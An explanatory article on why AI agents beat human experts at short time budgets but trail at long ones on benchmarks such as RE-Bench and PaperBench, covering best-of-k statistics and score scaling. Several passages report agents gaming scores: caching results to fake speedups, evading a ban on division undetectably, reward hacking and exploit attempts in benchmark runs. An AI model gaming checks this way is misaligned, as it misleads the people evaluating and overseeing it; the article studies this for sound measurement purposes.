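# Many short attempts by AI agents and long efforts by human experts on AI research tasks

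## What is being compared: attempts, time budgets and scores

On some machine-learning engineering tasks, AI agents score higher than human experts when both have two hours, but lower when both have 32 hours. The best-known case is RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks that the AI evaluation organisation METR released in November 2024. The agents did best on it when their time was divided into many short attempts instead of spent on one long one.

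The 2025 AI Index from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, reports that the top AI systems of 2024 scored four times higher than human experts at two hours, but the experts outscored them two to one at 32 hours. These figures are easy to misread because an agent's hour and a person's hour are different things, and nobody worked for 32 hours to produce the human score at 32 hours.

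### A research-engineering task

Research engineering is the hands-on part of machine-learning research: writing training code, running experiments, and making models faster or better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes one RE-Bench task that tests this work, "Optimize LLM Foundry". The person or agent starts with a script that finetunes a language model (trains an existing model a little further on new data) and must cut the script's running time as far as possible without changing its behavior. A scoring program then times the edited script on 1,000 data points and takes the logarithm of the result, so each halving of the time improves the score by the same amount, whether from 300 seconds to 150 or from 150 to 75.

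The task has no right answer and no natural stopping point. Someone could fix one slow step in ten minutes and hand the script in, or spend a week on it. The condition about behavior matters because the easiest way to make a script fast is to have it skip the work. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) mentions models that occasionally made code look faster by storing an answer and returning it later instead of computing it (caching).

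The other tasks have different goals, such as lowering a model's prediction error or raising a chatbot's win rate against rivals, but a program can compute a score for each. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that METR (2026) describes as a small-scale version of language-model pretraining, also has a computable score, which is the time taken to train a model to a fixed level of error on eight H100 GPUs. Automatic scoring makes many short attempts practical because researchers don't have to spend hours judging each one.

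### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. To edit a file or start a training run, it needs a scaffold (some sources call it a "harness"), a program that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent is the model and the scaffold together.

In the plain scaffold in Kwa and colleagues' paper, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command after seeing that output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the run hits a preset limit. The scaffold also trims the history to fit what the model can read at once. On RE-Bench, the agent also has commands to score its current solution and list its earlier scores, so it can check during a run whether a change helped.

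Scaffolds can be much more elaborate. In one called Triframe, the model writes a plan, then three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It then rates all six commands twice, and the scaffold executes the one with the best average. Switching to Triframe significantly improved the performance of the model DeepSeek-V3 on METR's general tasks. On RE-Bench, though, METR's first trials went better with another scaffold, AIDE. So each score is for a model in a particular scaffold, and might well have been different with another one.

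### Four things called "time"

Clock hours are the time that passes between the start and the deadline. Hours of human labour are the hours a person works, and even for someone working alone, the total depends on what counts as work. *PaperBench* (2025), a test in which agents and people try to replicate AI research papers, had participants keep timesheets. It counted the time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, including overnight, when the participant may have been asleep.

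Tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, are a more natural measure of an agent's effort than hours. The number of tokens a model processes in an hour depends on the servers it runs on. METR noted that its RE-Bench results were sensitive to the hosting company's speed, because the agents had a time limit and the same model can take more steps in that time on faster servers. For its general tasks, METR limited both tokens and time, to two million tokens and ten hours.

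Time budgets can also be measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) allowed each run one GPU for 24 clock hours, or at most 24 GPU-hours. METR (2026) gave each agent working on the NanoGPT speedrun access to 32 GPUs for runs of up to five days. A five-day run lasts 120 clock hours and can use up to 3,840 GPU-hours.

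Because these quantities come apart, two runs of equal length can cost very different amounts. *MARS* (2026) gives a clean example on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions in which agents try to earn medals:

| System | Clock hours | Cost | Share of competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 24 | $60.5 | 43.1% |
| AIRA-dojo | 24 | $39.0 | 24.4% |
| MARS, short version | 4 | $9.6 | 28.4% |

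A chart with hours on the horizontal axis doesn't show differences in cost. MARS and AIRA-dojo both had 24 hours, but MARS cost over 50% more. The four-hour version of MARS scored higher than AIRA-dojo's 24-hour run at about a quarter of the cost. Human experts cost far more. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assume, eight hours of expert work costs about $1,150.

### Attempts, time budgets and best-of-k

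An attempt, or run, is one try at a task from the starting state, with no memory of other tries. The time budget is the total number of hours allowed on the task, whether used in one attempt or split across several. Best-of-k is the highest score among k independent attempts.

METR's evaluation of DeepSeek-V3 split each time budget into 30-minute runs and kept the best result. The one-hour score was the better of two runs, the two-hour score the best of four, and the four-hour score the best of eight. The four-hour point on the agent's curve therefore doesn't measure how the model would perform with four unbroken hours. The run length was METR's choice, and for OpenAI's o1 it used two-hour runs.

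The human scores for long time budgets come from the same method. METR had experts work for eight hours, then used the best result from two experts as the 16-hour score and the best from four as the 32-hour score. METR warns that this might not accurately represent what people could do with more time. Four experts working separately can't build on what the others learned, as one person could over 32 hours.

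Best-of-k also rewards luck, because it keeps a lucky guess and discards the other attempts. METR left one of the seven tasks out of the DeepSeek-V3 evaluation for this reason. In that task, the agent has to predict good settings for a large training run from much smaller experiments, and models often did well by happening to pick good numbers.

Agents often stop well before using up their budget. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark with budgets of 40 to 120 minutes per task, most agents used up their time, but OpenAI's Codex running GPT 5.5 used only about half of it on average. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two much longer projects, in which each agent could check its remaining tokens, computing power and clock time. Both projects used less than half of the money budgeted for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline,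 shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

A 30-minute run is not always equivalent to the first 30 minutes of an eight-hour run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a test of one agent under several time limits, with prompts that were almost identical apart from the limit and the reminders of how much time was left. Scores at the same elapsed time differed significantly depending on the total budget. The paper interprets this as the agent balancing exploring new ideas against improving old ones differently when it has more time left. The score partway through a long run is therefore a poor estimate of what a short run would have scored.

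### Three ways to spend eight hours

Suppose an agent has eight hours to speed up the training script. It could work straight through, or make sixteen separate 30-minute attempts and submit the fastest script. It could also make the sixteen attempts in four rounds of four, passing on everything it learned in each round to the next.

| How the eight hours go | Runs at the same time | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
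| One 8-hour run | 1 | 8 hours |
| Sixteen independent 30-minute runs | 16 | 30 minutes |
| Sixteen 30-minute runs in four rounds, results passed on | 4 | 2 hours |

Each row adds up to eight hours of agent time, but the rows differ in how long a series of discoveries can get when each depends on the one before.

The single long run can do serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Speeding up a script involves a lot of this. Suppose the agent finds that loading the data takes most of the time. It has to fix the loading before it can see how much the next-slowest part matters, and the best fix for that part may depend on how it fixed the loading. Eight hours is enough time for many such steps in sequence.

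The sixteen separate runs are independent parallel attempts, meaning that they share no information until someone picks the best. They would still count as parallel if a single computer ran them one after another over eight hours, because each run would start without anything learned in the others. If the slow data loader is the obvious first discovery, the agent may make it sixteen times. The advantage is that a bad early decision spoils only half an hour of work rather than the whole eight hours.

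The four rounds are shared parallel work, in which runs proceed side by side and results pass between them. Runs in round two don't have to rediscover the data loader. However, the longest chain is two hours, a quarter of what the single run allows, and runs must spend some of their time reading earlier findings. A bad idea can also spread if round one passes on a change that looked like an improvement but wasn't.

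Real set-ups mix these. In METR's NanoGPT runs, one agent could run many experiments at once and read the results as they came in, so what counts as a single attempt could include parallel work with shared results. METR's informal impression was that this made the agent's experiments slightly more ambitious than in earlier runs on one local eight-GPU machine.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Seconds, prediction error and win rates cannot go into one average as they stand, so METR rescales them. On every RE-Bench task the starting solution scores 0. A reference solution, which an expert made over much longer than eight hours, scores 1. If $x$ is the raw result, the scaled score is

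$$s = \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{reference}} - x_{\text{start}}}$$

For the training script, $x$ is the logarithm of the running time. In an invented example, the starting script takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 75, which is two halvings. A script that takes 150 seconds halves the time once and scores 0.5. One that takes 37.5 seconds halves it three times and scores 1.5, because the formula doesn't cap scores at 1. For comparison, METR reports that experts averaged 0.64 on RE-Bench after eight hours.

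Ratios of such scores are easy to misread, because the zero point depends on the starting code that the task's designers chose. If an agent gets the invented script down to 150 seconds and a person gets it to about 252, their scores are 0.5 and 0.125. The agent has scored "four times higher", although its script is only about 1.7 times as fast. If the designers had supplied a slower starting script that needed 600 seconds, the same final scripts would have scored 0.67 and 0.42, a ratio of 1.6 to one.

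Score ratios are most misleading at small time budgets, where at least one of the scores is likely to be close to zero. *PaperBench* found that human scores took hours to start rising, perhaps because participants were still digesting the paper. When the human score is that small, the ratio can be large even when the agent's score is low. A ratio of four could come from scores of 0.4 and 0.1 or from scores of 0.04 and 0.01, and in neither case would it mean that the agent works four times as fast or could replace four people.

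The scoring scale affects the size of a lead more than it affects which side is ahead. On a single task, changing the zero point or the reference solution changes both scores but never their order, so the crossing point, the budget at which human experts begin to score higher than agents, does not change. In an average over several tasks, a different reference solution on one task changes how much that task counts, which can shift the budget at which the two average curves meet.

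## The RE-Bench experiment and its crossing curves

To find a crossing point, researchers need scores for both people and agents at several time budgets, which few tests provide. In 2026, METR noted that most benchmarks of agents' skill at improving AI training report no human score or report one at only a single budget of eight or 40 hours. RE-Bench is an exception because METR recorded experts' scores after both two and eight hours and tested agents at a range of budgets.

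### Seven open-ended tasks

METR intended each task to take an expert about eight hours. It chose problems that need experimentation, programming skill and efficient use of computing power, and it expected agents to do quite poorly on them compared with human engineers. Kwa and colleagues describe the seven tasks and how a program scores each one:

| Task | What the person or agent must do | Raw score |
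|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a finetuning script run faster without changing its behavior | Logarithm of the running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast GPU program that computes running totals of a function's values | Logarithm of the time taken on 100 billion random inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) are in the wrong order | log(loss − 1.5) |
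| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best model size and number of training steps for a large training run, using only runs less than one-fiftieth as big | Loss with the chosen settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that predicts text without using division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, into a good chatbot | Average win rate against two other versions of GPT-2, with another model as judge |
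| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Subtracting 1.5 from the loss and then taking the logarithm makes a given reduction count for more when the loss is already low. Going from 3.0 to 2.25 improves the score as much as going from 4.5 to 3.0, because both halve the distance to 1.5.

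Some of the tasks also rule out the obvious solution. Restricted Architecture MLM forbids division and exponentiation, which standard language models use throughout, so nobody can complete it by copying a standard design. Some AI models have got around the ban by using forbidden functions indirectly, in ways the scoring program can't detect. Kwa and colleagues say this cheating didn't meaningfully affect their results.

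### The human experts

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per task, from 61 people with professional experience in machine learning. It recruited them through its staff's professional networks, from applicants for its research jobs, and by contacting graduate students. It matched people to tasks in their areas of expertise. They logged in remotely to an environment nearly identical to the one the agents used.

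METR asked the experts both to reach a good score within two hours and to get the best score they could by the end of eight. It acknowledges that this may have lowered their scores at both points. Spending the first two hours on quick improvements leaves less time for a slower plan that would pay off by hour eight, while starting with the slower plan may leave little to show after two hours. The two-hour scores also come from partway through a longer attempt, so they don't show what the experts would have done if they had expected to stop at two hours.

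The experts could use language models for help, which METR didn't allow on its general tasks. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. The human curve therefore shows how experts performed with access to the AI tools of the time. This makes the agents' lead at two hours more impressive, but it also means that the experts' lead at 32 hours may be partly due to AI.

### How the agents used their hours

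METR chose a scaffold and run length for each model. It settled on 30-minute runs for DeepSeek-V3 after a little experimentation and after seeing how other models had done with different run lengths. Anthropic's Claude models used a variant of the Flock scaffold instead of AIDE.

The same time budget could therefore mean very different things. The table below extends METR's method to 32 hours:

| Time budget | Human experts | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 |
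|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Score partway through an 8-hour attempt | Best of 4 runs | 1 run |
| 8 hours | One 8-hour attempt | Best of 16 runs | Best of 4 runs |
| 16 hours | Best of 2 attempts by different people | Best of 32 runs | Best of 8 runs |
| 32 hours | Best of 4 attempts by different people | Best of 64 runs | Best of 16 runs |

From two to eight hours, the human score rises because the same people keep working, while the agents' score rises because METR adds more runs and keeps the best one. No agent in the table works for longer than two hours at a stretch, however large the budget.

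METR's choice of settings may have made the agents look slightly better than they were. If researchers pick a run length because it did well on certain tasks, and then report scores on those same tasks, some of the apparent advantage may be luck. METR had no separate practice tasks for RE-Bench, and says it therefore did less tuning there than on its general tasks.

### What the 32-hour human score measures

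In Stanford HAI's AI Index, agents scored four times as high as experts at two hours, while experts scored twice as high as agents at 32 hours, so the curves cross somewhere between those time budgets. These ratios also mean that the experts' growth factor was eight times the agents'. If the agents' score had risen by half, for instance, the experts' score would have risen to 12 times its starting value.

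The human points beyond eight hours are best-of-k results, and no single attempt lasted longer than eight hours. The rise from eight to 32 hours therefore shows how much experts' results vary. It doesn't measure how much anyone improves after the first eight hours, so it isn't evidence that people gain far more than agents from sustained effort.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose four experts each work for eight hours on a task and score 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 1.16. Their average is 0.64, the same average that METR reports for RE-Bench. If we pick two of them at random and keep the better score, we get about 0.90 on average, which a chart would show at 16 hours. If we keep the best of all four, we get 1.16, which it would show at 32 hours. The human score would climb across the chart even though no expert worked for more than eight hours.

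The 32-hour score also depends heavily on a few strong attempts. If a task has ten human attempts, a random group of four includes the best one 40% of the time, and the second-best is the highest in another 27% of groups. Two people would therefore determine the result in about two-thirds of the possible groups, and the human score at 32 hours could have been quite different if one of them had not taken part.

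The agents' scores at 32 hours are also best-of-k results, so METR uses the same method for both groups. But the experts differ in skill as well as luck, while repeated runs of an agent use the same model. Taking the best of four human attempts therefore partly selects the most skilled person for the task. A company could get that benefit if it had four engineers who could each spend a day on the task, but not if it had one engineer for four days.

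One person working for 32 hours might do better or worse than the best of four people working for eight hours each. The single person could spend the second day on ideas discovered during the first, but they could also run out of ideas or be poorly suited to the task. The published 32-hour score is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for what sustained work could achieve.

RE-Bench therefore supports a narrower claim than the common summary. METR observed the same people continuing to work between two and eight hours, so their progress over that period is evidence about sustained effort. Beyond eight hours, the evidence is about what a group of experts can achieve if someone keeps the best result. In 2026, METR wrote that agents outperform humans at low budgets and underperform them at high budgets. This holds whether the extra human hours come from one person or four.

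*PaperBench* provides better evidence about longer work. Its human participants worked part-time over four weeks and could build on their earlier work. The agent, which used o1, had a single 36-hour run. It led at first and made most of its progress in the first hour, but its score then largely stopped rising, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours.

The curves cross in *PaperBench*, where the human curve extends well beyond eight hours of work on the same problem. This makes it harder to argue that the human advantage at large budgets is only a result of pooling different people's scores. The comparison doesn't isolate stamina, though, because the human total includes hours when experiments ran unattended, and participants could rest and think between sessions. The agent also had to use its time in one long run, and separate attempts might have given it a higher score, as they did on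 RE-Bench.

### How fair the comparison is

Seven tasks is a small sample of research engineering, and METR used only six in its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation. Each task made up a sixth of an agent's average score, so a big improvement on one could noticeably raise it. METR also repeated the tasks only a few times. It ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on each task and most other agents at least four times, but ran the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only twice on Optimize LLM Foundry.

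*PaperBench* also found agents ahead early and people ahead later, on a different kind of task. This makes it less likely that the crossing is an accident of METR's choice of tasks. It helps little in estimating when the crossing happens, because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, scoring and how they allocate an agent's time.

#### Experts who hadn't seen the code before

RE-Bench compares agents with capable newcomers, but people who already know a codebase can be much faster. Kwa and colleagues tested this on software issues that weren't part of RE-Bench and came from one of METR's projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the project's maintainers. On one issue, a maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 81. On another, the maintainer took 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and produced a fix that still needed changes.

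If the RE-Bench experts had even part of that disadvantage, engineers who knew the code might overtake the agents much sooner. But the agents hadn't worked with the code before either, and METR's tasks need much less background knowledge than a typical task in the middle of a large project. The disadvantage was probably smaller on RE-Bench than on METR's own software, though it's hard to say by how much.

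Even self-contained tasks require people to look things up. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts at METR's tasks and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of information, such as how to set up a network connection. A language model has much of this information available immediately. This probably helps agents most when time limits are short and an hour of reading and looking things up takes half of a person's time.

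#### Clear scores and quick feedback

A person or agent working on RE-Bench knows what counts as success and can find out whether a change helped. Many real projects lack both advantages. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticises METR's tasks as tidy, isolated projects with clear success criteria. It cites METR's "messiness" scale, which counts how many of 16 features of real-world work a task has. The RE-Bench tasks and those in HCAST, METR's broader collection of software tasks, average 3.2 out of 16, and none scores above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

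Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for the tasks' length, and seemed to struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. Agents might therefore lose their early lead sooner, or never have it, on work messier than RE-Bench's tasks.

METR's defence is that agents have been improving at a similar rate on its messier and tidier tasks. That is a good reply to the claim that progress is limited to tidy tasks, but it doesn't show that the curves for people and agents would cross at the same budget on messier work, because an agent can improve quickly and still be behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) names RE-Bench and *PaperBench* as tests of tasks more directly relevant to frontier research. They may well be the closest available tests, but neither includes deciding which problem is worth working on.

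#### Scaffolds and run lengths

A better scaffold might have raised the agents' scores. METR says it's impossible to prove that a model couldn't do better, and it did only basic tuning for DeepSeek-V3. It also expected agents to score meaningfully higher with a larger total time budget across attempts. A scaffold that helped mainly at large budgets would make the curves cross later, or not at all within the range METR tested. The experts' lead at 32 hours therefore applies only to the models and scaffolds in the experiment.

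At least one of METR's choices may have helped the agents. METR discarded runs that ended in server errors, but some agents may have caused those errors through careless work, so leaving out the runs could make an agent look more reliable than it was.

METR also chose run lengths to suit the agents, while every human attempt lasted eight hours. People might have done better if their time had been divided differently. For example, on a task where the first idea matters a lot, the best two-hour score among four experts could be higher than one expert's eight-hour score. METR recorded the scores at two hours, so its data would allow a rough check of this.

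But a better division of human time could only raise the human curve. It would widen the experts' lead at 32 hours and could reduce the agents' lead at two hours. The second effect is probably small, because four people splitting two hours would each have only 30 minutes to read the instructions, understand the code and improve it. The agents' early lead seems to depend more on how quickly they can start than on METR dividing human time badly.

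### Later models on the same tasks

The original comparison covered models from 2024, and METR soon tested others on the same tasks. METR reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek-V3, with eight hours per task, did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. The model's score was the best of sixteen half-hour runs, while each human score came from a single eight-hour attempt. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't speed up algorithmic progress in AI by much.

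The same report shows how much the results depend on the model. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one, and it scored well below both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent's curve crosses the human curve at its own point, so a statement that AI agents fall behind after a certain number of hours is only meaningful if it specifies the model and scaffold.

Newer models didn't always score higher on RE-Bench. In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, o3 did worse than other models on five RE-Bench tasks. Yet Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, at about 110 minutes, which was above the long-run trend.

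In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *why does metr score o3 as effective for such a long time*, a commenter advised against reading much into the low RE-Bench result because it covered only five tasks, while METR's broader set had almost 200. That seems right, because a fall of 0.5 on one of five tasks lowers the average by 0.1. A single RE-Bench average is therefore weak evidence that one model is better or worse than another.

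Cheating makes later scores harder to interpret. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of reward hacking on its tasks, in which an AI system gets an impossibly high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the work. Best-of-k makes this problem worse because if one run in sixteen cheats without anyone noticing, its false score becomes the result instead of being diluted in an average. METR reviewed some of DeepSeek-V3's runs by hand for this reason and found no cheating.

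Researchers have also used RE-Bench without showing the crossing. To estimate time horizons, Kwa and colleagues counted an agent's RE-Bench score as a pass if it reached the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours, and as a fail otherwise. According to METR's 2026 post, the reports that accompanied Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also compare results on AI research benchmarks with thresholds based on human time.

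A pass shows that an agent has reached the level of an average expert after about a day's work, but not whether experts would outperform the agent with three more days. Finding out would require giving experts that extra time. METR's more recent work on the NanoGPT speedrun instead compares agents with people in dollars.

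## Why repeated attempts raise the best score

Giving an agent more runs on RE-Bench raises its final score, even though no single run improves, because runs on the same task turn out differently and a larger set is more likely to include a good one. The size of the gain depends on how much the runs vary and on whether anyone can tell which is best.

### The chance of at least one success

The simplest case is a task that a run either solves or doesn't. Suppose each 30-minute run has probability $p$ of solving it, whatever happens in the other runs. One run fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

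$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Runs | Total hours | Chance of a success if $p=0.1$ | Chance of a success if $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 8 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 32 | 99.9% | 47% |

An agent that usually fails can become almost certain to succeed if it gets 64 tries. But the formula applies to one task with a known $p$, and it can be badly wrong if $p$ is an average over many tasks.

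In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct try repeatedly to fix each software issue in the SWE-bench Lite test. They counted an issue as solved if any attempt fixed it. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

That is a large gain, but it came much more slowly than the formula would predict from the average. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved, five attempts would have solved about 58% of them and 250 practically all. But the issues varied in difficulty, so the early attempts solved most of the easy ones, and further attempts helped only with those the model had a small chance of solving.

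On some problems, the chance of success may be zero or close to it. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed data that Brown's team released, including 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-70B-Instruct at each of 140 programming-contest problems. The model never solved 87 of the problems.

### The best of several scores

RE-Bench tasks are scored rather than marked pass or fail, so the question is how high the best score will be. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that one run scores $x$ or less. The best of $k$ independent runs scores $x$ or less only if every run does, which has probability $F(x)^k$. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this to prove that the expected best of two or more runs is higher than the expected score of one run whenever scores vary.

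If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected best of $k$ runs is

$$m+\kappa_k s$$

where $\kappa_k$ is the expected highest value among $k$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give $\kappa_k$ as about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. For 64 it is about 2.34.

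Suppose 30-minute runs have a mean score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows the expected best score for a normal distribution and for two others with the same mean and standard deviation but more very high scores:

| Distribution of scores | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs | 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
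| Power law | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

If scores are normally distributed, each fourfold increase in the number of runs raises the expected best score by less than the one before. Going from one run to four adds about 0.21, but going from 16 to 64 adds only about 0.12. Extra runs seldom produce a very high score, since only about one run in 740 would score above 0.8.

If scores follow an exponential distribution, each extra 0.14 of score halves the share of runs that reach it, and about one run in 55 scores above 0.8. After the first few runs, each fourfold increase in the number of runs adds roughly the same amount to the best score. If scores follow a power law, doubling the score always cuts the share of runs that reach it to about a fifth. The best of four runs is then lower than under a normal distribution, because four runs usually miss the rare high scores, but each further fourfold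 increase raises the best score by more than the last.

Real tasks could resemble any of these. If speeding up a program depends on one trick that few runs discover, the upper tail may be heavy. But every program has a fastest possible version, so the gains must eventually shrink. A researcher can't determine which case applies from the mean and standard deviation alone, because they are the same in all three rows.

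### Estimating best-of-k from a limited number of runs

The obvious way to measure best-of-16 is to make 16 runs and take the highest score. That gives only one observation, and another 16 runs might give a very different one. A better method is to make a larger number of runs, $n$, and average the best score over every possible group of $k$. If $x_{(1)}$ is the lowest score and $x_{(n)}$ the highest, that average is

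$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,x_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the chance that run $i$ is the best in a random group of $k$, which requires the other $k-1$ members to come from the $i-1$ runs ranked below it. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average.

For the four invented expert scores in the previous section, 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 1.16, the weights for the best of two are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 0.90. Drawing two scores at random and allowing the same one to come up twice gives only 0.83, because a pair that repeats one run includes only one attempt. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares the two methods and reports that the second is biased downward.

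For tasks that a run either passes or fails, the formula becomes simpler, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. If $c$ of the $n$ runs succeed, the estimated chance that a group of $k$ includes a success is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With two successes in 16 runs, the estimate for four runs is 45%.

An unbiased estimate of best-of-$k$ can still be very imprecise. The highest-scoring of the $n$ runs gets a weight of $k/n$, so if researchers estimate best-of-16 from 20 runs, a single run gets 80% of the weight. They need many more than $k$ runs to get a stable estimate.

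The method also can't estimate results for more attempts than the researchers ran. Sixteen attempts can barely distinguish a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries from one that it never solves, yet with 1,000 attempts the model would have a 63% chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second. Singh and Singh calculated, for four sets of mathematics and programming results, that 16 attempts at each problem would leave the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, even with an unlimited number of similar problems. Any curve that continues past the tested number of attempts therefore depends on an assumption about the hardest problems.

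### How much repeated runs differ

Repeated runs help as much as these formulas predict only if the runs differ, a scorer can identify the best one, and each run is long enough to produce something worth scoring.

Copies of one model have the same training and usually the same prompt, so they tend to try the same things. If all 16 runs fix the slow data loader and then stop, the best script will hardly be faster than the average one.

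Correlation can describe this overlap. Suppose half of the variance in scores comes from something that all the runs share, such as whether the model's favourite approach suits the task. The correlation $\rho$ between any two runs is then 0.5, and the expected best becomes

$$m+\kappa_k s\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

In the normal example, the expected best of 16 falls from 0.55 to 0.45, which is about the expected best of six independent runs. To predict the gain from repetition, a researcher therefore needs to know how much runs vary on the same task. Variation between tasks doesn't add to that gain, because an agent can't submit its result from an easy task as the answer to a hard one.

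Recent agents' scores vary a lot between attempts at the same task. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as training small language models, speeding up databases and designing an aircraft. Each model made eight attempts per task, with a limit of four to 18 hours per attempt. Scores run from 0% for the starting solution to 100% for an estimate of what is achievable. For the seven strongest models, the best of eight attempts averaged 13.7 to 18.3 points higher than a typical attempt.

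Repeated attempts helped the weakest model, Inkling, much less. Its average score was 1.1%, and its best-of-eight score was only 3.8%. On six of the 26 tasks, none of its eight attempts beat the starting solution.

Scores can also vary without the ideas varying much. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 research and engineering tasks. The models' best scores were closer together than their average scores, because the weaker models were less consistent. But the researchers, with help from AI judges, reviewed each model's best solution to each task and classed only three of the 252 as novel. Most of the solutions adapted or combined established techniques.

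The review didn't measure how similar the runs were, so it can't give a value for $\rho$, but it suggests that repeated runs differ partly in how well the agents carry out familiar ideas. This variation is enough to raise the best score, though 64 runs may contain far fewer than 64 different approaches.

### Picking the best run

A scorer that makes random errors will favour runs that had lucky errors. Suppose true scores have standard deviation $s$ and the scorer adds independent noise with standard deviation $e$. If both are normal, the share of the winner's measured lead over the average run that is real is, on average,

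$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If the noise in the earlier example is as large as the true spread of 0.2, the best of 16 runs will have an expected measured score of about 0.70. Only half of its lead over the average of 0.2 is real, so its expected true score is 0.45. Without noise, the researcher would have chosen a run with an expected score of 0.55. The noise exaggerates the reported result and leads the researcher to choose a worse run.

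Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems that improve their own instructions. A language model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the system picked the one that did best on a small set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the winner's lead over the average version shrank on new questions to between 1% and 51% of its measured size, depending on the model and task.

Reusing the same questions over many rounds also made the final score misleadingly high. In a separate experiment, the score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the system used 16 questions for selection, but by only one to five points when it used 256.

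Scoring the winner again can correct the reported result. Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* that one fresh score of the winning candidate is enough for an unbiased estimate of how well this selection method performs. But rescoring the winner can't recover a better run that scored lower the first time.

On RE-Bench, an agent can run the task's scorer on its own work. On many other tasks, agents have to choose using the examples they have, while the final score depends on cases they haven't seen. Cole and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among eight attempts on 21 tasks, averaged over all 14 models:

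| How to choose the attempt | Average score on unseen cases |
|---|---|
| At random | 25.8% |
| Best score on the provided cases | 32.2% |
| Best score on the unseen cases, chosen in hindsight | 38.0% |

Choosing the attempt that scored best on the provided cases captured about half of the possible gain. The share varied by task. It was 99% for training a model to solve chess puzzles, where the provided puzzles resembled the unseen ones, but zero for detecting faults in unfamiliar machines, because every attempt got a perfect score on the provided data. On the software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every provided check and then scored zero on the unseen cases.

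Machine-learning competitions have similar problems. Agents on MLE-bench usually hold back some training data to check their work. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes several ways this check can mislead them. An agent may tune its solution to the same held-back data it later uses to choose a winner, a programming bug may inflate the score, or a lucky division of the data may make a poor solution look good. More attempts increase the chance that one of these problems produces the apparent winner.

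Deliberate exploits also become more likely as runs accumulate. Cole and colleagues found that agents tried to get a score without doing the intended work in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such attempt would be 19% in a set of 16 runs and 57% in a set of 64. Most of these attempts earned nothing, partly because the final scoring ran separately from the agent's workspace. Eight earned a score, which the researchers changed to zero.

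### One long run or many short ones

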